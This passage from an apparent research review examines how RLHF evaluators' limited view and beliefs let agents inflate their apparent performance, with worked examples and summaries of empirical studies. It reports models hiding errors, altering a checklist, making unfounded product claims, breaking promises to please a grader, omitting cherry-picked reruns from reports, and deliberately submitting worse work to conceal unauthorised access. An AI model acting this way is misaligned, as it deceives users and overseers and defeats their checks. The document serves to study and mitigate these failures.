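The third reason comes from human error. A user has to choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can provide a full manual, which states the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better. A user who reads the summary expects the better option to be worth 4.

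If the user follows the noisy choice rule with β = 1, the summary leads to an average return of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86. With the manual, the user sometimes learns that the difference is only 1, and then picks the wrong option 27% of the time. With the summary, the user always sees a difference of 4 and picks wrongly less than 2% of the time.

The paper suggests that a long manual is also easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this. The summary's advantage comes entirely from the choice rule, under which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The advantage reverses for very inconsistent users. With β = 0.1, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39. The paper acknowledges that experiments with human subjects are needed to test whether withholding details helps real people.

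#### How much to hide

Interference has a drawback when the user also has useful information. To measure this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products and averaged the results over 30,000 trials. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one visible to the user and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. The assistant could hide products before the user chose.

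When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. As the assistant learned more about the products, hiding more of them became worthwhile. A user who chose almost at random did best when the assistant hid four of the five products and so made the decision itself.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate when the assistant has its number for every product and the user reliably picks the best-looking product left. The average is 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, because the choice uses only the user's information, and also 1.33 if it hides four products, because the choice then uses only the assistant's. If the assistant hides the two or three products with its lowest numbers, the average rises to 1.42 because the choice uses information from both.

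## Describing and measuring evaluators' beliefs in practice

Belief-aware reward learning needs the evaluator's whole belief matrix. In the CUDA example, the matrix covers five logs and eight trajectories, so it has 40 probabilities. But a run of 100 commands, each of which can succeed or fail, has 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could write down a probability for each, and no evaluator has such probabilities in mind. A person who reads a log may think the installation probably worked without comparing complete histories of the machine.

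### Features instead of trajectories

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, the properties of a run that matter to the evaluator. Their aim is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their human supervisors.

Each trajectory τ has a true strength f(τ) for each feature, and each feature has a weight w, which is how much the evaluator values it. The return is the weighted sum:

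G(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₙfₙ(τ)

The evaluator cannot see the true strengths. After an observation o, they have a believed strength b(o) for each feature, and they judge the observation with the same weights:

score(o) = w₁b₁(o) + w₂b₂(o) + … + wₙbₙ(o)

A program given the true and believed strengths can work out the weights from the evaluator's choices. It can then calculate the return of any trajectory, including those that look the same to the evaluator.

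The belief matrix is a special case of this scheme. If each believed strength is the average of the true strengths under the evaluator's probabilities, the score equals the expected return (B·G)(o). But the believed strengths can also be rough impressions that aren't based on probabilities.

The CUDA example needs only three features if the evaluator minds hidden failures no more than visible ones (r = 0). They are installed drivers, with a weight of 1, installed CUDA, with a weight of 10, and a failed attempt, with a weight of −5. With p_H = 0.5, the evaluator's beliefs and scores are:

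| What the log shows | Drivers | CUDA | Failed attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Drivers installed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Drivers installed, error | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Both installed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Standard RLHF treats the scores as returns, so it values a hidden failure after the drivers are installed at −1.5 and a visible one at −4. A program that also has the middle three columns can instead work out the value of each event. Adding the drivers message to an empty log raises the score by 1, so the drivers are worth 1. Adding an error message raises the believed strength of a failed attempt by 0.5 and lowers the score by 2.5, so a failed attempt is worth −5. The last log has a CUDA installation in place of the failure in the log above it and scores 15 more, so CUDA is worth 15 − 5 = 10. With these weights, hidden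 and visible failures both have a return of −4, so hiding an error does not increase the return.

### When feedback settles the weights

Even when the evaluator's beliefs are known, feedback can leave some ambiguity about returns. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it rules out this ambiguity, meaning that any two sets of weights that explain the evaluator's judgements equally well also give the same returns, apart from a harmless constant. Theorem 2.11 of their paper establishes when this holds.

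The three-feature model is complete. The feedback determines the return for stopping after installing the drivers, even though no log in the table leaves the evaluator convinced that the agent did this. The true feature strengths for stopping there are 1, 0 and 0. Doubling the believed strengths for the drivers-only log and subtracting those for the log with drivers and an error gives the same three numbers. Combining the scores for these logs in the same way gives 2 × (−1.5) − (−4) = 1, the correct return.

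Completeness can disappear when the evaluator cares about one more thing. Suppose that r = 1 again, so a hidden failure is worse than a visible one and needs a feature of its own. These two sets of weights then explain the choices equally well:

| Feature | True weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA installed | 10 | 12 |
| Visible failure | −5 | −3 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | −2 |

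The alternative weights raise the score of every log by 2, so they predict the same probability as the original weights for each comparison. But they score a hidden failure higher than a visible one. A program given the evaluator's exact beliefs could still select the alternative weights and train the agent to hide its errors.

The doubt would go away if the evaluator sometimes saw a drivers-only log with a reliable note that the agent had hidden a failure. They would value that log at 1 − 6 = −5. The alternative weights give −1, which is 4 higher, rather than 2 higher as for the other logs, so comparing this log with the others would rule out those weights.

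### Using a richer model than the evaluator's own

Developers rarely know which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré propose using a belief model rich enough to include them. This richer model covers the evaluator's model if, whatever the evaluator values, it has a set of weights that reproduces both the true returns and the evaluator's scores.

The four-feature CUDA model includes the three-feature model as a special case. It can represent an evaluator who thinks only about failed attempts, with equal weights of −5 on visible and hidden failures, or one who minds hidden failures more, with unequal weights. Developers therefore don't have to know in advance which kind of evaluator they have.

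Theorem 3.2 shows when such a model can replace the evaluator's own. Because the richer model covers the true one, some set of its weights gives both the right scores and the right returns. The program may find a different set that gives the right scores, but if the richer model is also complete, all such sets give the same returns, so the program's returns are correct too.

The second requirement matters because, with only the five original logs, the four-feature model is incomplete, even for an evaluator with r = 0 whose own three-feature model is complete. Weights of 1 for drivers, 11 for CUDA, −4 for a visible failure and −3 for a hidden one raise every score by 1 and would again favour hiding errors. Adding features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's model but harder to learn the weights. If n features vary independently across trajectories, comparisons must involve at least n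 + 1 different observations to determine all the weights. Even that may not be enough, because some observations are redundant. In the five CUDA logs, for example, an error message has the same effect with and without drivers.

Theorem 3.5 links covering to linear translation between sets of features. Suppose that each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of features in the richer model, written here with a prime:

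fᵢ(τ) = Mᵢ₁f′₁(τ) + Mᵢ₂f′₂(τ) + …

bᵢ(o) = Mᵢ₁b′₁(o) + Mᵢ₂b′₂(o) + …

The numbers M must be the same in both lines. Substituting these sums into the formulas for the return and the score turns each into a weighted sum of the richer model's features, with the same new weights in both. The richer model therefore covers the evaluator's. In the CUDA example, the feature for a failed attempt is the sum of the features for a visible failure and a hidden one, both in what happened and in what the evaluator believes.

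#### Building a model from a neural network

Listing everything that matters in a large software project by hand is much harder than listing four features. Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Such a network turns an input into long lists of numbers, which could serve as the features. Nobody would need to name the evaluator's features, as long as each one is close to a weighted sum of the network's features.

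The network would have to represent the evaluator's mistaken beliefs as well as the truth, and small errors in representing those beliefs can be harmful. Suppose the belief model wrongly sets p_H to 0.8 for the earlier evaluator, who has r = 0 and p_H = 0.5. An error message now appears to raise the strength of a failed attempt by only 0.2, but it still lowers the score by 2.5. The program therefore assigns a penalty of 12.5 to a failed attempt and a value of only 2.5 to CUDA. If attempts succeed half the time, trying to install CUDA appears to lose 5 on average, when it actually gains 2.5, so the program trains the agent to stop after installing the drivers. The evaluator's choices would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong weights fit every comparison exactly.

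A network's capability might itself cause this kind of mistake. The network could recognise that an installation had failed from small clues in a log that the evaluator would miss. Its reading of the log would then be more accurate than the evaluator's but less useful for interpreting the evaluator's choices.

Lang and Forré's paper contains theory but no experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried a covering model on human feedback. Researchers could start by asking people to read logs and report what they think happened, then checking whether a network's features predict those reports, including the mistaken ones. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* argues that belief modelling relies on hand-specified belief states, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. Using features taken from a network might avoid this problem, but only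 if they match people's beliefs closely enough.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Experiments have shown that evaluators' beliefs can affect their comparisons, although the beliefs tested were about an agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* considers a car that can reach its destination along a cliff edge or by a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so an evaluator comparing short clips of the two routes has to consider how well the car would drive after the clips end.

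The researchers build this into the choice rule. For each action in a clip, they use its advantage, which is how much better that action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. Their version calculates the advantage as if the agent followed the policy that the evaluator imagines. The evaluator then prefers clip c to clip c′ with probability

P(c preferred to c′) = σ(β(A_belief(c) − A_belief(c′)))

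where A_belief is the discounted sum of those advantages over the clip. The older regret-based rule has the same form but assumes that the agent will behave optimally.

This can go wrong when an evaluator overestimates the agent. In a small example, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky action leads to a second decision where the agent either wins 1 or loses 1. An evaluator who expects the agent to win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the safe action is better.

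#### How much a wrong belief can cost

The ideal belief, in this theory, is one that leads to the best policy that training can produce from a fixed set of comparisons. Theorem 4.3 limits the loss when an evaluator's belief differs from the ideal. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, then

J(policy trained on the ideal belief) − J(policy trained on the evaluator's belief) ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

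With δ = 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 5. With γ = 0.99 it is at most 50, and without discounting there is no limit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent can return to the same state and repeat the mistake.

The proof assumes that evaluators compare single steps and never choose by accident, and that the trained policy is consistent with every preference. It also assumes a separate entry for each state, so a mistake in one state cannot spread to others as it could in a neural network. The researchers extend the bound to several mistakes by using the largest δ, which seems too optimistic. If an evaluator overrates one action by δ and underrates its rival by δ, the gap between them changes by 2δ, so the bound should be twice as high.

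The researchers also simulated a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated evaluators assumed some amount of randomness when they compared its runs. The average returns after training were:

| Chance of a random move | Evaluator assumes none | Evaluator assumes the right amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
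| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was very unreliable, because evaluators who assumed perfect control taught it to walk beside the cliffs. At 10%, though, assuming perfect control gave a better result than the accurate belief. The experiment therefore supports the concern about overconfidence more than a general rule that accurate beliefs are best.

#### Changing beliefs with a video

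To test whether real people's beliefs affect their choices, the researchers recruited 259 participants for a study of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In one clip of each pair, the car drove faster and left less room for error.

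The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, leaving 46 people in each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the safer clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

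The study shows that a single video can shift preferences, but it gives only indirect evidence of why. A crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check, the researchers asked the two groups that had watched a video what skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers for safety concerns. People who had seen the crash expressed more safety concerns, which suggests that their view of the car had changed. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 participants and every less confident answer, so the effect might differ in ordinary feedback.

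#### Ability and hidden events

These participants could see everything that happened in each clip. They were uncertain about what the car would do next, whereas the belief matrix describes uncertainty about what has already happened. An evaluator may be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, someone who watches a complete recording of a failed installation knows what happened but may still misjudge whether the agent would succeed next time.

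The two kinds of belief also affect each other. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent is equally likely to stop after installing the drivers or to try CUDA and hide any error. They then see the drivers-only log. If they believe attempts succeed 90% of the time, the probability of a hidden failure is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If they believe attempts succeed only 10% of the time, it is 0.45/0.95, or 47%. A video that makes the agent look skilful could therefore make evaluators less suspicious of a missing message.

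The researchers recommend telling evaluators about known limitations and showing them new examples of the current policy's behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that the examples must be representative, because leaving out failures would manipulate the evaluators. Even a representative selection can mislead evaluators who see only part of each run; for example, randomly chosen logs from an agent that hides errors contain no error messages.

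### Measuring what a listener believes

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) quantifies beliefs about facts. In its simulated conversations, one language model knows the facts and pursues a goal, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Another plays a listener who is not told to be suspicious. The other three tasks involve nutrition advice, a request for a charity donation and bargaining over a set of items.

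The facts are a list of features, each true or false, such as whether the house has a garage. A separate language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each one. The researchers then calculate belief misalignment:

misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of turns by the speaker

The error is the sum of the distances between belief and truth across all features. Suppose a house has five features and the buyer begins with a belief of 0.5 in each, for a total error of 2.5. After four turns by the seller, the buyer is rightly certain about three features, wrongly certain that there is a garage, and still undecided about the fifth. The error is now 1.5, so the misalignment is (1.5 − 2.5)/4 = −0.25.

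The seller in this example lied about the garage, but three true statements outweigh the lie. If the buyer cares mainly about the garage, they may still greatly overestimate the house. Belief misalignment counts every feature equally, whereas the overestimation error E+ depends on how much the evaluator values each one. Belief misalignment also counts mistakes that make the house look worse than it is.

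The measure can also miss an omission. In the researchers' formal model, the listener trusts whatever the speaker states and learns nothing from silence. If the speaker left an error unmentioned, the listener's belief about it would not change, so that feature would add nothing to the score. The CUDA evaluator is less naive, since p_H represents the evaluator's suspicion about what the log leaves out.

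#### Agreement with human ratings

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, 15 from each of four tasks. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, higher than the four other measures the researchers tried. The next best, at 0.738, measured how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it. Counting false statements gave 0.609. With only 60 conversations, the margin of error around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over 0.738 may be due to chance.

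These ratings test whether the measure matches people's idea of deception. For belief-aware reward learning, the important question is whether the estimated beliefs match those of a human listener, which the ratings do not test because the listener was also a language model.

#### What instruction tuning changed

The researchers tested eight language models, all released by 2024, without telling them to deceive. Another model judged about 26% of the speakers' turns deceptive. Belief misalignment averaged 0.41 after the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so the average does not mean that 41% of beliefs were false.

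They also compared two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often includes RLHF:

| Task | Smaller model (8B), before and after | Larger model (70B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.52, 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.31 |

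Misalignment rose only in the house-showing task, where a seller can gain by making the house sound better than it is. This fits the idea that a model misleads more when it benefits, but it doesn't test the theory of deceptive inflation, because instruction tuning changes many things at once and didn't use the buyers' reactions.

#### Training against false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training signal for the smaller Llama model in the house-showing task. They had 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and another 2,400 for testing. Several methods reduced misalignment:

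| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gave the best result, cutting misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The researchers report no significant sacrifice in performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Some of that loss may be desirable, since an honest seller should sometimes fail to attract a buyer whom the house wouldn't suit. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward. A larger Llama model that was asked to be truthful still had a misalignment of 0.75, higher than that of any seller in the table.

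Lang and Forré would use a belief model to infer an evaluator's values from their choices, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues penalise the speaker for leaving the listener with false beliefs. Their penalty can be calculated without inferring the listener's values, but it requires the true features of every house, which the simulation supplies. To apply it to a coding agent that may have hidden a failed installation, someone would first have to find out whether the agent had done so.

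## Evidence from trained language models

It is easier to check what a language model has done when the task has a known answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

### An early test with human evaluators

In one task, the model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The other task was writing Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average.

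The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They tried two reward models for the questions. A task-specific one was trained to imitate people's untimed judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one was trained to imitate users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests. This rule stood in for human judgement because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

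Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
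| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Wen and colleagues did not use the terms of Lang and colleagues, but their figures translate easily. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, correctness is the true value J and approval is the observed value J_obs. E+ is then the share of all answers that were wrong but approved, and E− the share that were right but not approved. The error rate is E+ plus E−, while approval minus correctness is E+ minus E−. Treating correctness as unchanged gives:

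| Change after training, in percentage points | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +11 | +5 |
| Questions, general reward | +8 | −1 |
| Programs | +14 | 0 |

Each point of real improvement in correctness would lower the first column and raise the second by half a point. All three cases therefore look like deceptive inflation relative to the model before training. None is clear evidence of overjustification, which requires both E− and correctness to fall.

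#### Limited time or a limited view?

These evaluators could see everything they needed, but they had only three minutes to read a typical passage that would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Their errors came from limited time and skill. The theorem covers such errors because it allows evaluators to have any beliefs, but the remedy may be different. Evaluators who cannot finish the passage need more time or help, rather than the better log that would help someone who cannot see an error message.

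People spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each case.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's false evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. After training, wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the model's attempt before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

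The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing. This is similar to an agent limiting what the evaluator can see, because evaluators had all the code but could understand less of it in ten minutes.

#### Right answers that people did not approve

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

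On the questions, this looks like underestimation. Training had rewarded the right choice regardless of the argument, so the arguments were often unconvincing. Evaluators therefore tended to answer "unsure", which counted as not approving. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

These runs also provide a better reference policy than the untrained model. The models trained on imperfect rewards were correct less often than those trained on correctness, but gained more approval. By the algebra behind the theorem, they must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the correctness-trained models. Deceptive inflation almost certainly occurred, since the models trained on imperfect rewards gave more wrong answers and people accepted wrong answers more readily. Overjustification may also have occurred, if better arguments persuaded people to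 accept more of the right answers. Comparing how many right answers evaluators rejected from each model would test this.

### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward and found serious problems in the code. The code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all and scored the argument with only the question and the two possible answers as context.

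The model could therefore do little better than chance, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. In the rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, while keeping the other changes, the model learned little, but its correctness no longer fell as its reward rose. The original decline therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or the way it answered.

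Wen and his co-authors replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators cannot check long texts either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since an evaluator who judges an argument without the story has a limited view in Lang and colleagues' sense. But their theory assumes that the agent sees the full state. Here the agent lacked the story too, so even the best available policy could hardly improve on guessing, and training could reward little except persuasion.

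The correction changed what both models could see, so it does not show which change mattered more. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The task-specific reward model was also not given the story. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

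The human results still show that these particular models became more convincing when wrong, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when a model has the information to learn the task properly. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

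Two other early experiments are relevant to the same incentive. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on deliberately flawed rewards and saw a model alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated users' approval and found that they learned to manipulate particular users. The checklist closely resembles the CUDA log, since the user sees a record of the work instead of the work itself. Both experiments demonstrated misleading behaviour, but they did not measure E+ and E− against an optimal policy.

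### A shopper who sees only the price

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop where the shopper sees only the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant about a particular feature, such as whether a device supports 5G. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about that feature in the cheapest product. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), which proposes feedback given in hindsight as a remedy.

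| What the assistant knows | Says the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant seems to have known that many of its claims were unfounded. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question, and found that RLHF had weakened the link between what it believed and what it claimed. They conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

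The study does not report E+ or E−, because it measured the assistant's claims and not the shopper's beliefs. A simple calculation shows what the claims could do to somebody who trusts them. Suppose that half the products have the feature, which is worth 1, and half lack it. The shopper believes any definite claim and values a product at 0.5 if the assistant expresses uncertainty. With the remaining answers from the study included, the results would be:

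| | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| After RLHF | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

This would be deceptive inflation relative to the earlier model. E− also falls, but only because the assistant now says yes to almost everything. J stays the same because it is calculated from the value of the products themselves and excludes any bad purchases that follow.

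A suspicious shopper would discount the claims, so E+ would be smaller. The result still fits the theory's prediction for agents that write their own reports. The cause here is the shopper's limited view, since this shopper could not look up the feature even with unlimited time.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model may make false claims out of a fixed habit that training has rewarded, or it may adapt them to whatever it thinks will earn approval. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for the second possibility. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, which included no safety training.

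They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other version, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models behave, so that the model could not copy an example.

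The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. It broke the promise this often:

| Copy of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

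If the copy from late in training had followed the leadership's wishes, the difference would have been reversed. In one example, the copy wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, then that the grader runs tests and would mark an unfinished task as failed. It promised never to use the tool and used it anyway. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

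The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies were more likely to follow the grader's preference over those of users, the leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on short programming problems and the promise task but mixed on two of the other main tests. Models that others had trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

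This study doesn't measure deceptive inflation. The grader is a program, nobody estimated its E+ or E−, and the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader's preferences, not what the grader could see. The study is relevant to whether an agent that hides errors would find another way to hide them if developers removed the command it usually uses. An agent that acts on its beliefs about the grader might do so, or it might become honest as soon as it thought the grader would reward honesty. The late copy's 9% is only partly reassuring, because that copy's honesty depended so heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

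### Reports that overstate the results

More recent models also produce misleading accounts of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared each model's method with a recent one, developed by humans, that neither model had seen.

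Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes them similar to the CUDA log. Their omissions would still mislead a reader who relied on them.

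Here the true value J would be the method's real improvement. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and removed the parts outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. The observed value J_obs would be the improvement a reader expected after reading the report, which Epoch did not measure. There was also no reference policy, such as the same model trained by people who had checked its experiments.

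The test shows the behaviour but not its cause. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. The models may have learned the behaviour from feedback on reports that looked impressive, from automatic rewards for high scores, or from human papers that play down failed attempts.

### The missing evidence on overjustification

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of overjustification in a trained language model. Outside the toy simulations by Lang and colleagues, researchers do not seem to have measured both the fall in E− and the loss of true value when a model spends resources on unnecessary proof of its work or pads a report with true but unwanted detail.

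Research on misleading AI tends to measure how often bad work passes as good. Wen and colleagues, for example, report how often people approved wrong answers. But a model can also fail by spending effort on making right answers look right, which this measure leaves out. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* has a similar gap. Its monitor checks an agent's whole run for deception, and a verifier turns confirmed findings into penalties, but the score does not account for good work that the evaluator missed.

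A model that submits worse work to hide cheating may look like it is overjustifying, but it is not. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That suspicion would have been justified, so hiding the cheating keeps the overestimation error E+ high instead of correcting an underestimate.

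### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test the software examples with real language models and real people. An agent would install software on a test machine, evaluators would compare its logs, and researchers would inspect the machine afterwards. The agent should be able to hide errors and to sacrifice some performance to prove it succeeded, so that either deceptive inflation or overjustification could occur.

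Both returns must be on the same scale. To obtain the true return, researchers could show evaluators the complete record, without a time limit, and ask what each result is worth to them, including the annoyance of a long log. To obtain the observed return, they would ask other evaluators with the same preferences to value the run from the log alone. Ordinary comparisons leave an unknown constant in the returns, so they aren't enough. If that constant were 1, an evaluator who was right about everything would seem to overrate every run by 1. A few runs with nothing hidden would help fix the scale, since careful evaluators should give them the same value in both conditions.

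The reference policy could be a copy of the model trained on judgements of the complete record. It would show what training can achieve when evaluators see everything, although it would not be perfectly optimal. The flaws in the study by Wen and colleagues suggest that, before blaming the feedback, researchers should also confirm that the agent has enough information to do the task well and that its correctness can improve under a good reward.

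An experiment could test whether the failure comes from the evaluators' limited view or their limited time. Four groups of evaluators would judge the same kinds of run, seeing either the log or the complete record, with either three minutes or unlimited time. Researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each group's judgements. If only the complete record prevented the failure, the limited view would be the likely cause. If extra time with the log also prevented it, the evaluators had overlooked or misunderstood something in the log.

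The theory makes predictions precise enough to test. In the NumPy example with a 50% chance of success, suppose evaluators who see the Python-only log believe there is only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed quietly. Standard RLHF should then choose the verbose log if the penalty for its annoyance is below 3, and skip NumPy if the penalty is higher. Just below that threshold, the verbose policy has a true value of about 1.5, compared with 3 for installing quietly. Researchers could ask evaluators for their beliefs before training, vary how annoying the log is, and check whether the agent switches at the predicted threshold.

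They would also have to count the good runs that evaluators used to underrate, since E− can fall just because the agent stops producing those runs, as when it skips NumPy.

Detecting small changes in E− would require a fairly large study. If evaluators reject good work in 10% of one model's runs and 5% of another's, researchers would need about 430 judged runs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 250 runs from each, the number of problems Wen and colleagues used, the chance would be only a little above 50%.

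## Showing the evaluator more instead of modelling beliefs

Belief-aware reward learning leaves the evaluator's view unchanged and tries to correct for it afterwards. Developers can instead show the evaluator more, so that the observed value J_obs moves closer to the true value J. In the CUDA example, a log that the agent could not edit would be enough, because a drivers-only log would then always mean that the agent had stopped.

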